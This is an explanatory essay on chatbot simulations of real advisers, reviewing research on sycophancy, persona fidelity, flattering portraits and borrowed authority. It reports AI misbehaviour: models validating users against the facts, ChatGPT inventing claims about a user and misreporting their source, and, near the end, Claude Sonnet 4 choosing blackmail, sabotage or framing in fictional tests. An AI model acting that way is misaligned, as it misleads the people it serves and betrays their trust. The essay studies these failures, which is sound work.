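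One of Forethought's examples concerns a product manager at the bank Monzo who feels "the itch" to do something else, perhaps to start a company. In the proposed reply, the model sketches several options and asks what is behind the itch. When the manager says his work is monotonous and he wants more meaning, the model warns that many founders find their work monotonous too, and asks what meaningful work would look like to him. When the pharmacist asked his chatbot for Margit's opinion, it gave one without questioning him first. Under Forethought's instructions, it might have asked why he was tempted and whether Friday was a real deadline, and then suggested that he try to reach the real Margit before then.

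Forethought compared such replies with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models often went straight into a detailed analysis without enough context. So dropping Margit's name would not have been enough to get good advice. The author spent only a couple of days on the project and calls the conclusions very tentative. The approach could also annoy a user who has a clear question and doesn't want to hear that he has framed it badly, and the draft allows the model to raise benefits to society that he never asked about. Forethought's test is whether he would thank the model for it, now or in hindsight.

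A user can combine a named viewpoint with plain questions. The pharmacist could ask what someone like Margit would notice, then ask the model to drop the role and list what further information it needs. No experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on real decisions, but in 2026 one user with a doctorate in philosophy tried something similar on himself. He asked eight tools how he might improve his life goals and scored each reply from −5 to +5 for how much insight he felt it gave him.

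Three commercial guidance tools scored −2, 0 and 1. One of them lets users talk to famous philosophers. It gave him Sartre, whose reply helped him little, but its ordinary chat asked better questions and scored 1. ChatGPT scored 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1, then 2 when he told it to be a gifted teacher of wisdom, partly because it suggested goals he had forgotten to list.

The highest score and one of the two lowest came from the same long instructions for playing an invented companion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed them and told him, based on a single page about his life, that his goals were a defence against grief, and he gave it −2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first refused, then agreed to play the part but soon drifted back to its usual manner. He gave it 4, and weeks later he still valued what it had said about his motives. He tried each set-up only briefly and knew which tool had written each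 reply. His scores also measured how the advice felt to him, and advice can feel insightful to people because it matches what they want to believe about themselves.

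## When the simulated adviser agrees with the user

Suppose the pharmacist dreads moving and hopes someone will tell him to stay, and the simulated Margit does. That may be good advice, and agreement alone doesn't show a fault. But if the chatbot would have told him to go had he sounded keen to go, it is only repeating his own preference in Margit's voice.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user even when that makes its answer less accurate or its advice worse. A model that told every pharmacist to stay on the wards would be biased but not sycophantic, because its answer would not depend on what the user wanted.

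### Agreement, kindness and tact

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grading program first checks whether the user's claim deserves support, then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. "You did the right thing" can therefore be fair or sycophantic, depending on the user's situation.

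Kindness and tact concern how an adviser speaks, which is separate from whether it agrees with the user. "I can see you want this settled, but you haven't read the contract" is kind, though the pharmacist would rather not hear it. A blunt answer such as "Stay. Stop fussing" may be exactly what he was hoping for.

Personal advice seldom has a correct answer, so Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, examine how a reply treats the user's "face", the positive self-image a person wants to keep in a conversation. They define social sycophancy as preserving face to excess. When one user asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish on a tree branch in a park with no bins, OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Another user, a longboarder, asked how to become more fearless after several bad falls and near misses with cars. One person replied that fear is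 a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence and never questioned the goal.

Across 3,027 requests for advice, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for humans. They offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for humans, but this difference is hard to interpret because comforting someone is often appropriate. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different measure, objects that appropriate warmth and flattery affect such scores in the same way, so a model could improve its score by becoming cold.

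The wording of a reply may not show what kind of agreement it contains. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) gave a model personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The personas produced clearly different patterns inside the network, but a classifier given only the text identified the kind of agreement correctly 57.8% of the time.

### How training on approval can produce it

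Companies post-train their models partly on people's approval. In the usual method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second network learns to predict their choices. Training makes the model more likely to write replies that this network scores highly. If people tend to pick replies that agree with them, the model learns to agree with users.

Another language model can also do the grading. In the version that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used, the model writes several replies to one message and the grader gives each reply a reward $r_i$. The program compares this with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards in the group:

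$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

(This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose the grader gives 7 to three replies that question the pharmacist's plan and 7.1 to a fourth that praises it. The fourth reply gets $A = 1.73$, and would get the same for a score of 8, because dividing by $\sigma$ removes the size of the difference. So when replies are otherwise equally good, even a slight preference for agreement in the grader can train the model to agree more.

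The evidence that people prefer agreement is weaker than this explanation might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta graded how validating the replies were in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models, the preferred reply was more validating than the other in 28.4% of comparisons, less validating in 19.8%, and equally validating in the rest. That gap was 8.6 points, compared with 10.6 in the second collection and 1.5 in the third. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

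Personal conflicts may be an exception. When Chatbot Arena users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap in favour of the more validating reply was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, the gap was −2.3 points in the collection with the smallest overall gap, whose designers recruited people from five countries to study differences in values. The gap seems to depend heavily on who compares the replies and what they think their task is.

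Well-meant grading criteria can also introduce the problem. When researchers asked a model to write marking criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with criteria that emphasised one of 20 such values, and again with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies after the first kind of training and 36.9% after the second. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they used 20 random values instead, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

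Users' ratings give companies a further reason to build models that avoid disagreeing with them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, given one of four sets of instructions. On average, participants rated the version told to put accuracy first 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and a strongly sycophantic version 4.47. They also trusted the accuracy-first version less than the model without special instructions. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to factual questions, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary model 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

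Making the model even more agreeable did not raise its ratings further. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so participants may have disliked the colder tone more than the disagreement. In a second study, people revised emails using the model's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good under all four sets of instructions. Sycophancy probably does less harm when someone wants help with an email than when they want to know whether they are making a mistake.

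### How the user's wishes get into the reply

A simulated adviser can agree with the user even if the model has no tendency to please him. One reason is that he chooses the adviser. If the pharmacist wants to stay, he may think of Margit, who spent her career in hospitals, before he thinks of a former colleague who left and doesn't regret it. He can also keep simulating people until one agrees with him. If he simulates four old bosses, and each is equally likely to say "stay" or "go", independently of the others, the chance that at least one says "stay" is $1 - 0.5^4$, or 94%. People have always done this with real mentors, but a chatbot lets him do it in five minutes without any mentor finding out that he asked the others.

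He also writes the description of Margit. Her two refusals and her dislike of complaints about pay both point towards staying. If he leaves out her regret, even a model that follows his description perfectly will give him the answer he hoped for. Correcting the model only when he dislikes its verdict can have the same effect.

The way a user tells a story can also affect the model's verdict. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested models on quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, along with versions told from the other side. In one version, a 15-year-old is angry with a mother who went to a sports bar for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother has gone out for "a much-needed night with my coworkers". In the researchers' example, the model tells each of them that they are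 not at fault.

Even an honest adviser who heard only one of these accounts might side with the person telling it. A good adviser would at least ask what the other person would say. The real Margit might also know the people involved, which would make her less likely than her simulation to be misled by a one-sided story.

### Does a persona make it worse?

Telling a model to play a character could make it more sycophantic if the character is eager to please, or less sycophantic if the instruction moves the model away from its usual obliging Assistant persona. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested this on 13 small open models. They wrote 275 short descriptions of invented people, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories and a monk who prays for the suffering. Each model filled in a personality questionnaire for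 each character to score its agreeableness.

The researchers then presented every character with 4,950 opinions, each ending with a request for agreement such as "don't you agree?". The model had to agree (scored 1), disagree (0), or partially agree or disagree (both 0.5). The table shows average scores for five of the models.

| Model | No persona | All personas | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
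|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters agreed with the user more, but the more and less agreeable halves of the characters never differed by more than about eight points out of 100. For one model, the paper's abstract reports an effect five times as large as the one in its tables. Whether a model had a persona at all usually mattered more than how agreeable the persona was. In the same nine models, even the more agreeable half agreed with the user less often than the model did without a persona. Gemma 3 1B was the clearest exception, because almost any persona made it agree more.

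This is mildly encouraging for the pharmacist, but the test measured agreement rather than sycophancy. The opinions were debatable, such as that schools should abolish grades, and some characters would sincerely share them. Nobody checked whether the same character would also agree with the opposite opinion. A model that rejects 95% of the opinions put to it is also not obviously a good adviser. All the models were small, and Shah and colleagues did not simulate any real people, so their results don't show whether a simulation of a known mentor agrees with a user more often than the mentor would.

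Instructions about manner can have larger effects. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini both sides of 1,591 quarrels. Without special instructions, it told both parties that they were not at fault in 25% of cases. Telling it to be supportive and to voice criticism only gently raised this to 41%, and telling it to put agreement first raised it to 63%. Telling it to judge claims on their merits lowered it to 19%. A user who describes his mentor as "always in my corner" may therefore get more agreement than he expects, while adding "judge this on its merits" seems to help only a little.

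### When the model knows the user

Good advice has to fit the person who receives it, so the pharmacist has reason to tell the chatbot about himself. Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations. But this information can make a model more likely to agree with him.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 American students, about 90 questions each. They then gave five models ten dilemmas based on Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to other Reddit users. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. When the models had no background information, 30% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% from Claude Sonnet 4 were sycophantic.

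When the prompt included a summary of what the student's conversations revealed, the rate rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full conversations raised it much less, by 12, 2 and 4 points respectively, possibly because the prompt with the summary also told the model to personalise its answer. For Llama 4 Scout, the rate rose by 25 points with the conversations and did not change significantly with the summary.

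GPT 5.1 showed no significant increase with either kind of information. It began at 41%, so it was already sycophantic, but its result suggests that a model can use personal information without agreeing more. The study was also small, with ten dilemmas and 38 students, and its summaries may differ from those that commercial chatbots keep.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger test, on 14 models with invented users. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed directly before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The rise was 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini and 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were probably responding to the match between the profile and the question. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

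The user's attitude made a bigger difference. Without a profile, inappropriate agreement averaged 34% when the message suggested that the user didn't want disagreement, and 14% when the user seemed open to it. So it might help the pharmacist to write that he could be wrong and wants to know how. Neither study tested a profile of an adviser such as Margit, which may work differently from a profile of the user.

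Most sycophancy research may also be a poor guide to the apps that ordinary people use. Researchers usually reach models through a programming interface for developers, whereas companies add their own instructions and features to the apps. Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek both ways, and the apps were generally more sycophantic. But DeepSeek took both sides of a quarrel less often in its app (43% of cases) than through the programming interface (82.3%).

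### What agreeable advice does to people

The best evidence on the effects is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. They first compared 11 models with human advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When the Reddit community had blamed the writer of a post for a quarrel, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

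They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged their side wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

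After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to repair. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those with a critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

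Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted their source more. They were also 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. The paper's title refers to this as dependence.

These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from critical replies making people feel guilty. The researchers also couldn't know who was at fault in the live conversations, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study measured what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what they later did. Still, the experiments with imagined quarrels, which did have an outside verdict, had results in the same direction.

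Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that an AI had written it. Those told it came from a person thought better of the adviser, but sycophantic replies shifted both groups' judgement about equally. Knowing that Margit's words come from a chatbot may therefore protect the pharmacist very little. The effects were also stronger among participants who saw the adviser as more objective, and the pharmacist may see Margit that way, since he picked her partly because she doesn't flatter anyone.

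Approval from a blunt person is normally good evidence, because she withholds it from bad plans. Suppose the real Margit would approve 80% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a sycophantic simulation approves 95% of good plans and 85% of bad ones. If a plan is as likely to be good as bad, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{good}) + P(\text{approval} \mid \text{bad})}$$

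Margit's approval raises the probability that the plan is good from 50% to 80%, while the simulation's raises it only to 53%. An objection from Margit lowers the probability to 20%, and one from the simulation, which seldom objects to anything, lowers it to 25%. With these figures, the pharmacist should give little weight to the simulation's approval but take its objections nearly as seriously as Margit's.

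### Reversing the question

The pharmacist can find out how much the verdict depends on his own wishes. He writes out the job offer once, with the same facts and the same description of Margit, and makes three copies. One ends with "I'm leaning towards staying", one with "I'm leaning towards taking it", and one states no preference. He turns off the chatbot's memory, asks each version ten times in new conversations, and has the model give a one-word verdict before its reasons. Suppose he gets these results:

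| How the question ends | "Stay" | "Go" |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards staying | 9 | 1 |
| No preference | 6 | 4 |
| Leaning towards going | 3 | 7 |

The share of "stay" verdicts falls from 90% to 30% when he reverses his preference. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The middle row suggests that the simulation gives no consistent verdict independent of his preference. He would not have noticed this if he had asked only once and felt relieved by the answer.

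Some change in the verdict can be reasonable, since what he wants is relevant to what he should do. If he told the real Margit that he would miss his patients badly, she ought to take that into account, so he should keep such facts the same in all three copies and change only which way he is leaning. He can also compare the reasons given in each copy. If the hospital pension is decisive when he wants to stay but "shouldn't hold you back" when he wants to go, the model is fitting its reasons to his preference.

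A consistent verdict isn't necessarily a good one. The simulation might return "stay" all thirty times because his paragraph mentions the two jobs that Margit refused. He can test this by deleting the sentence about those jobs and asking again.

If the pharmacist has quarrelled with someone, he can also ask for advice from that person's side. Suppose he got a colleague, Dev, to cover his weekend shift by mentioning a family matter, then went to an interview with the drug company. Dev missed his own daughter's birthday because of the shift and is furious. The pharmacist asks the simulated Margit, "Do I owe him an apology?" He then starts a new conversation, writes as Dev, and asks her, "Does he owe me an apology?"

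Both questions are about whether the pharmacist owes Dev an apology, so a consistent model would give the same answer to both. This avoids a weakness in Klem and Peters's test, which allowed a model only to blame the writer or clear him. In that test, a model that thought neither the mother nor the teenager had done anything wrong would have counted as sycophantic.

If the answers differ, the pharmacist still has to find out why. Perhaps he left the family matter out of his own version and remembered it only when he had to write as Dev. He can check by putting all the facts into both versions and asking again. If the answers now agree, his one-sided account caused the difference. If they still differ, the model's answers probably lean towards whoever is asking.

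## Flattering portraits of the adviser, the user and the model

Even if the pharmacist's simulation of Margit passes those tests, and so isn't sycophantic, it may be fairer, calmer and better informed than the woman who supervised him.

A flattering portrait is a description of someone that is more favourable than the truth. Unlike sycophancy, it can be the same for every user. It can portray the adviser or the user. It can also portray the Assistant character, because people ask Claude and ChatGPT what they would do in the user's place.

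### The adviser on a good day

The material a model learns from often already flatters the public figure it describes. People choose what goes into their memoirs and interviews, and the failures they describe tend to be ones that taught them something. Suppose a business coach has made forty big decisions, half of them good. Her books describe 80% of the good decisions and 20% of the bad ones, which makes sixteen good and four bad. A simulation that learned perfectly from her books would portray someone who is right 80% of the time.

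Comparing the simulation with the published record would not reveal this. Li and colleagues scored simulated answers against real interviews. A perfect score would have meant that the simulation talked the way the person talks to interviewers, but it would have shown little about how the person behaves in a meeting that is going badly.

Margit never wrote for the public, but her emails are selective too. She was writing to a junior colleague she was training, and she probably didn't tell him about the evening she shouted at a porter. The user may then leave out more, like the woman who described her grandmother to a chatbot without mentioning anything shameful.

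### Playing someone less able

Even a complete record of someone's lapses would help only if the model could reproduce them. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested whether models can play people who know less than the models do. They had more than 71,000 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils, aged about 8 to 11, gave to reading comprehension questions. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader and added that the pupil might not always be right.

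The real pupils got 69% of the answers right, and the models got between 95.6% and 98.5%. The pupils' scores also varied much more than the models', which clustered near the top. Random guessing got only 38% right, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was. The models answered too well, which is the same fault that made the twins in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* hyper-rational.

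*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "competence paradox". Prompting a model to play a novice doesn't make it unlearn how to solve a problem, so what it has learned still affects the novice's answers.

A more detailed description can help. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) first told models in one sentence to play a pupil who was above or below average at maths. The two prompts produced identical answers. The researchers then described the weak pupil at length, as someone who makes careless errors, counts on her fingers and gives up easily, and asked for realistic mistakes. The table shows how many of 100 school maths problems some of the models, all now old, solved.

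| Model | No persona | Weak pupil | Weak pupil, after the model revised its answer to fit her better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The paper's introduction says that most models' accuracy fell by less than 5%, but its results show this for only three of the seven models tested. The clearest failure is o1, which changed its style of reasoning to suit the weak pupil but still got the right answer. Claude's 27% isn't necessarily a success either, because the researchers had no real pupil to compare it with.

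*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied simulated pupils that teachers practise on. Each pupil had a written profile of what it knew and which mistakes it should keep making. The study examined 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile. In 37% to 67% of the departures, depending on the lesson, the pupil used knowledge or methods it should not have had. In another 8% to 12%, the pupil noticed its own misconception, or learned from the teacher when the profile required it not to. The researchers chose only conversations that contained departures, so these figures don't show how often simulated pupils depart from their profiles.

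They then repeated the teachers' questions that had led to such lapses. On a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3 departed from the profile in 62% of trials when it got the question alone, and in 70% to 90% when it also had some form of the earlier conversation. On a science lesson, the rate rose from 22% to between 33% and 47%. So if the pharmacist asks his simulated Margit a single question to check whether she knows too much about pension law, he may miss a problem that appears later in a long conversation.

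A simulation may also improve an adviser more subtly, by making her aware of her own bias, like the pupils who noticed their own misconceptions. Perhaps the real Margit undervalues money and has never realised it. If the pharmacist puts this in his description, the simulated Margit might say, "I know I'm too hard on people about pay," and then correct for it. She would be wiser than the real Margit, but her advice would lack the bias he was trying to include.

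The two studies disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. Balog and Bakken found that stronger models imitated pupils slightly less realistically, while Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally kept to the profile better. The instructions may explain the difference. A strong model can follow a detailed list of what a pupil gets wrong, but "a typical 10-11 year old" doesn't specify any mistakes. Xu and colleagues also took their repeated questions from conversations in which GPT-5.3 had already failed, which puts that model at a disadvantage.

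Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap by restricting the model instead of describing the pupil. In their system, the model first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, then has to answer from those statements alone. Nobody can remove a chatbot's knowledge of pension law this way, but the pharmacist could list specific things Margit doesn't know, such as how share options work. That would probably work better than calling her "not very financial".

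### Motives and hesitation

Advisers can also have motives they would rather not mention. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another model scored each performance, starting at 5, deducting points for words, actions and thoughts that didn't fit the character, and adding a small bonus for length. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for well-meaning characters with flaws, 2.71 for selfish characters and 2.62 for villains.

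The scores for heroes and for flawed but decent people are almost the same, so a simulation may capture Margit's sharp tongue well enough. The scores drop much more for self-interested characters. If Margit would urge the pharmacist to stay partly because she built up the ward team and can't bear to see it break up, a simulation might keep the advice but give a nobler reason, such as his duty to patients. This is a guess, since the scores are for fictional characters and come from a model's judgement, but the emails are also unlikely to show self-interest.

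Models have trouble portraying ordinary indecision too. *PersonaArena* (2026) describes stronger models, including GPT-5.1, playing characters who were quietly deciding about a purchase. The models kept the scene coherent but exaggerated one trait. A man who should have hesitated for sensible reasons became preoccupied with his image. If the pharmacist describes Margit as blunt, the model may play her as certain about everything, although the real Margit hesitated over her own job offers. Someone who wants to be told what to do could easily prefer the more certain version.

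A simulation can follow its description and still be shaped by the model's habits. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each story partway through and let six models continue it as the characters. At each of 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's action with what the same model did without the persona. The characters stayed recognisable and followed their descriptions, but all the stories became flatter and cooler than the originals and left conflicts unresolved. The study wasn't about advice, but the pharmacist might well see a cooler Margit who avoids conflict as an improvement.

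### A portrait that would fit anyone

If the pharmacist asks the chatbot to describe him or to answer as him, the portrait is of the user. In 2024, many people asked ChatGPT to tell them something about themselves that they might not know. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) tried this in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope*, after reading the few notes the chatbot had stored about him, for example that he used Python on a Mac, gave talks and had written some free software. From these notes, ChatGPT wrote that he combined efficiency with creativity and had a "natural ability" to make robust and resourceful tools. The reply no longer seemed insightful to Willison once he compared it with the notes.

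In a case from 2026, the chatbot also made up its evidence. A user asked ChatGPT where people's likes and dislikes come from, and accepted its offer to apply the answer to the user's own life. The first reply listed true details, including environmental law, Alaska and Switzerland. The next replies described the user as frustrated with colleagues who argue brilliantly about strategy but shut down when emotions come up. The user had no such preference and asked where this came from. ChatGPT answered that it had inferred nothing and that the user had described this many times. It added that the user often criticised people who panic before they understand the legal framework, which was also untrue.

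When the user insisted on one example, ChatGPT responded that the user had never said these things. This retraction is weak evidence by itself, since chatbots also retract correct claims under pressure. The user's own account is better evidence, because the user had talked to ChatGPT about ideas, not about colleagues. ChatGPT had the true details because the user had let it draw on earlier conversations, and those details probably made the false ones more believable. Searching those conversations would have been a better check than asking the model where it got its information.

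People recognise themselves in such portraits partly because of the Barnum effect, the tendency to accept a vague, general description as an accurate account of one's personality. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students in his introductory class a questionnaire about their hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

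Before they found out, the students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, giving it an average of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. They marked about ten of the 13 statements as true of themselves. Of the 39 students, 38 accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and 38 agreed that they sometimes seriously doubted whether they had made the right decision. Only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic.

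Most people do doubt their decisions, so the students weren't simply wrong. Forer's point was that people differ in how strong such traits are, whereas the sketch described something like the item mean and left out each student's deviation from it. Any student would have agreed with the sketch anyway, so agreement couldn't show that the questionnaire had detected anything about that student.

The students nevertheless approved of the test because they approved of the sketch. Even one student who accepted only five of the statements and gave the sketch 2 out of 5 gave the test 4. Something similar could happen with the pharmacist's simulation of himself. It might begin, "You want security, but part of you is afraid of standing still." If he recognises himself in this, he may find it easier to believe the advice that follows, which is to take the job.

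People may also later underestimate how much a portrait convinced them. Three weeks after the experiment, Forer asked the students to write down from memory how they had rated the sketch. Of the 16 students present who had given it the top mark, eight remembered giving a lower one.

Later experiments, which Dickson and Kelly (1985) review in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, found that people usually accept favourable sketches more readily than unfavourable ones. They also tend to rate a sketch as more accurate if they are told it was written specifically for them. A chatbot's portrait of its user is often both favourable and presented as personal. But participants who were asked directly whether a general sketch described them as unique individuals said that it didn't, although they still called it accurate.

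The effect also occurs with predictions attributed to AI. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour, supposedly from an AI system, astrology or a personality test. People found the AI predictions highly believable, and those who believed the astrological ones tended to believe the AI ones too. According to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a longer account of the research, participants found positive predictions more valid and more personal than negative ones.

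A chatbot can still learn something about its user. Desmarais (2026), in Euronews's *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports on researchers at ETH Zurich who studied 668 ChatGPT users. Their system predicted traits such as agreeableness from people's conversations with up to 60% accuracy. How good that is depends on the number of categories, since random guessing between two would be right half the time. In another test, ChatGPT estimated the personalities of 155 Czechs from short texts they had written. It did about as well as human judges, but its estimates were too positive on every trait.

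The pharmacist can therefore test the portrait. He could remove his name and ask three colleagues whether it describes them. If all three say yes, it probably contains little that is particular to him. He could also ask the model for a statement that most pharmacists would reject and the message it came from, then look up that message.

### The model's account of itself

Some people ask Claude or ChatGPT "What would you do in my place?" instead of asking it to simulate a mentor. The chatbot has no job or mortgage, so it can only describe what the Assistant character would do in an imagined life. That could still be useful if the character is sensible and the description is accurate, but the model may describe its own character too favourably.

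Personality questionnaires suggest that language models portray themselves flatteringly. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) gave several models a 100-question test and varied how many questions they got. All the models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, leaned towards socially desirable answers. *The Personality Trap* (2026) describes research in which this bias appeared once models could infer that someone was evaluating them. The answers may therefore partly reflect the test rather than a stable trait. Researchers also dispute whether such questionnaires are valid for language models.

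*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes models that avoided reporting less admired values, such as the pursuit of pleasure, when researchers asked about them directly, but expressed those values when answering prompts about particular situations. A model's list of its values may therefore be less informative than its answers to questions about a few concrete situations.

Models also invent a past for themselves. Users have collected examples of Claude saying that it lives in San Francisco, is a philosophy professor or has met Gwern. One collector had never seen it claim to be a teenage mother or a long-haul lorry driver. This pattern fits the persona selection model, since a network that has learned to write as a thoughtful, bookish character might fill in the life of such a person. The inventions offer some evidence about the character, but Claude has no such experience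 to draw on if it tells the pharmacist that it once left a secure job and never regretted it.

A model can also answer a moral question correctly but act against that answer. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had done things it often described as harmful when asked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published before that finding, attributed the incident partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incident involved hacking, which is very different from career advice, and the model was running without its usual safeguards against hacking.

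Companies try to make a model's description of itself match its behaviour by training its character. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So a model's description of itself could be accurate for one kind of conversation and misleading for another.

Anthropic's research also contains good evidence that character training can carry over. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this training lowered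 it to about 1%.

The researchers got the same result with about 3 million tokens of very different material as with 85 million tokens of the direct examples. In the new material, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, without having to act itself. The model trained on it also behaved better on a separate, broader assessment. So training on how to advise other people changed what the model did when it faced temptation. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wonders whether Claude's advice is connected to its conduct.

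Another experiment, which used documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% of trials. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might learn to recite its constitution without acting on it. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a story had a name other than Claude. Margit is a retired pharmacist rather than an AI, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that Claude's good character fully carries over when it speaks as her.

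These results are compatible because some training changes how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, particularly when it teaches reasons, though much training doesn't. All the experiments used older Claude models in dramatic, invented situations, so they provide little evidence about whether a current chatbot would behave as it claims when it helps someone choose a job.

The pharmacist can test whether the chatbot would point out a serious problem with his plan even if he seemed excited about it. He first asks the chatbot, and it says that it would. Then he starts ten new conversations. In each one, he writes happily about the new job, mentions in passing that he must repay £9,000 in moving costs if the company lets him go within a year, and asks only for help with his acceptance letter. If the chatbot raises the repayment clause in only four of the ten, he has evidence that it often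 fails to do what it said it would.

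## Authority, consent and responsibility when advice carries a real name

The pharmacist may not bother with tests like these if he already trusts the replies. He watched Margit catch other people's mistakes for four years. When a reply appears under her name and in her phrases, he will probably give it borrowed authority, meaning some of the trust that she, not the chatbot, earned, even though she has never seen the reply.

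A name on advice normally means that the named person formed the opinion and is prepared to answer for it. If Margit tells a man to turn down a job and he regrets it, she will hear about it, so she has a reason to think first and to admit when she doesn't know. A model answering as Margit has no reputation with him to lose, and if its advice turns out badly, he may think less of her.

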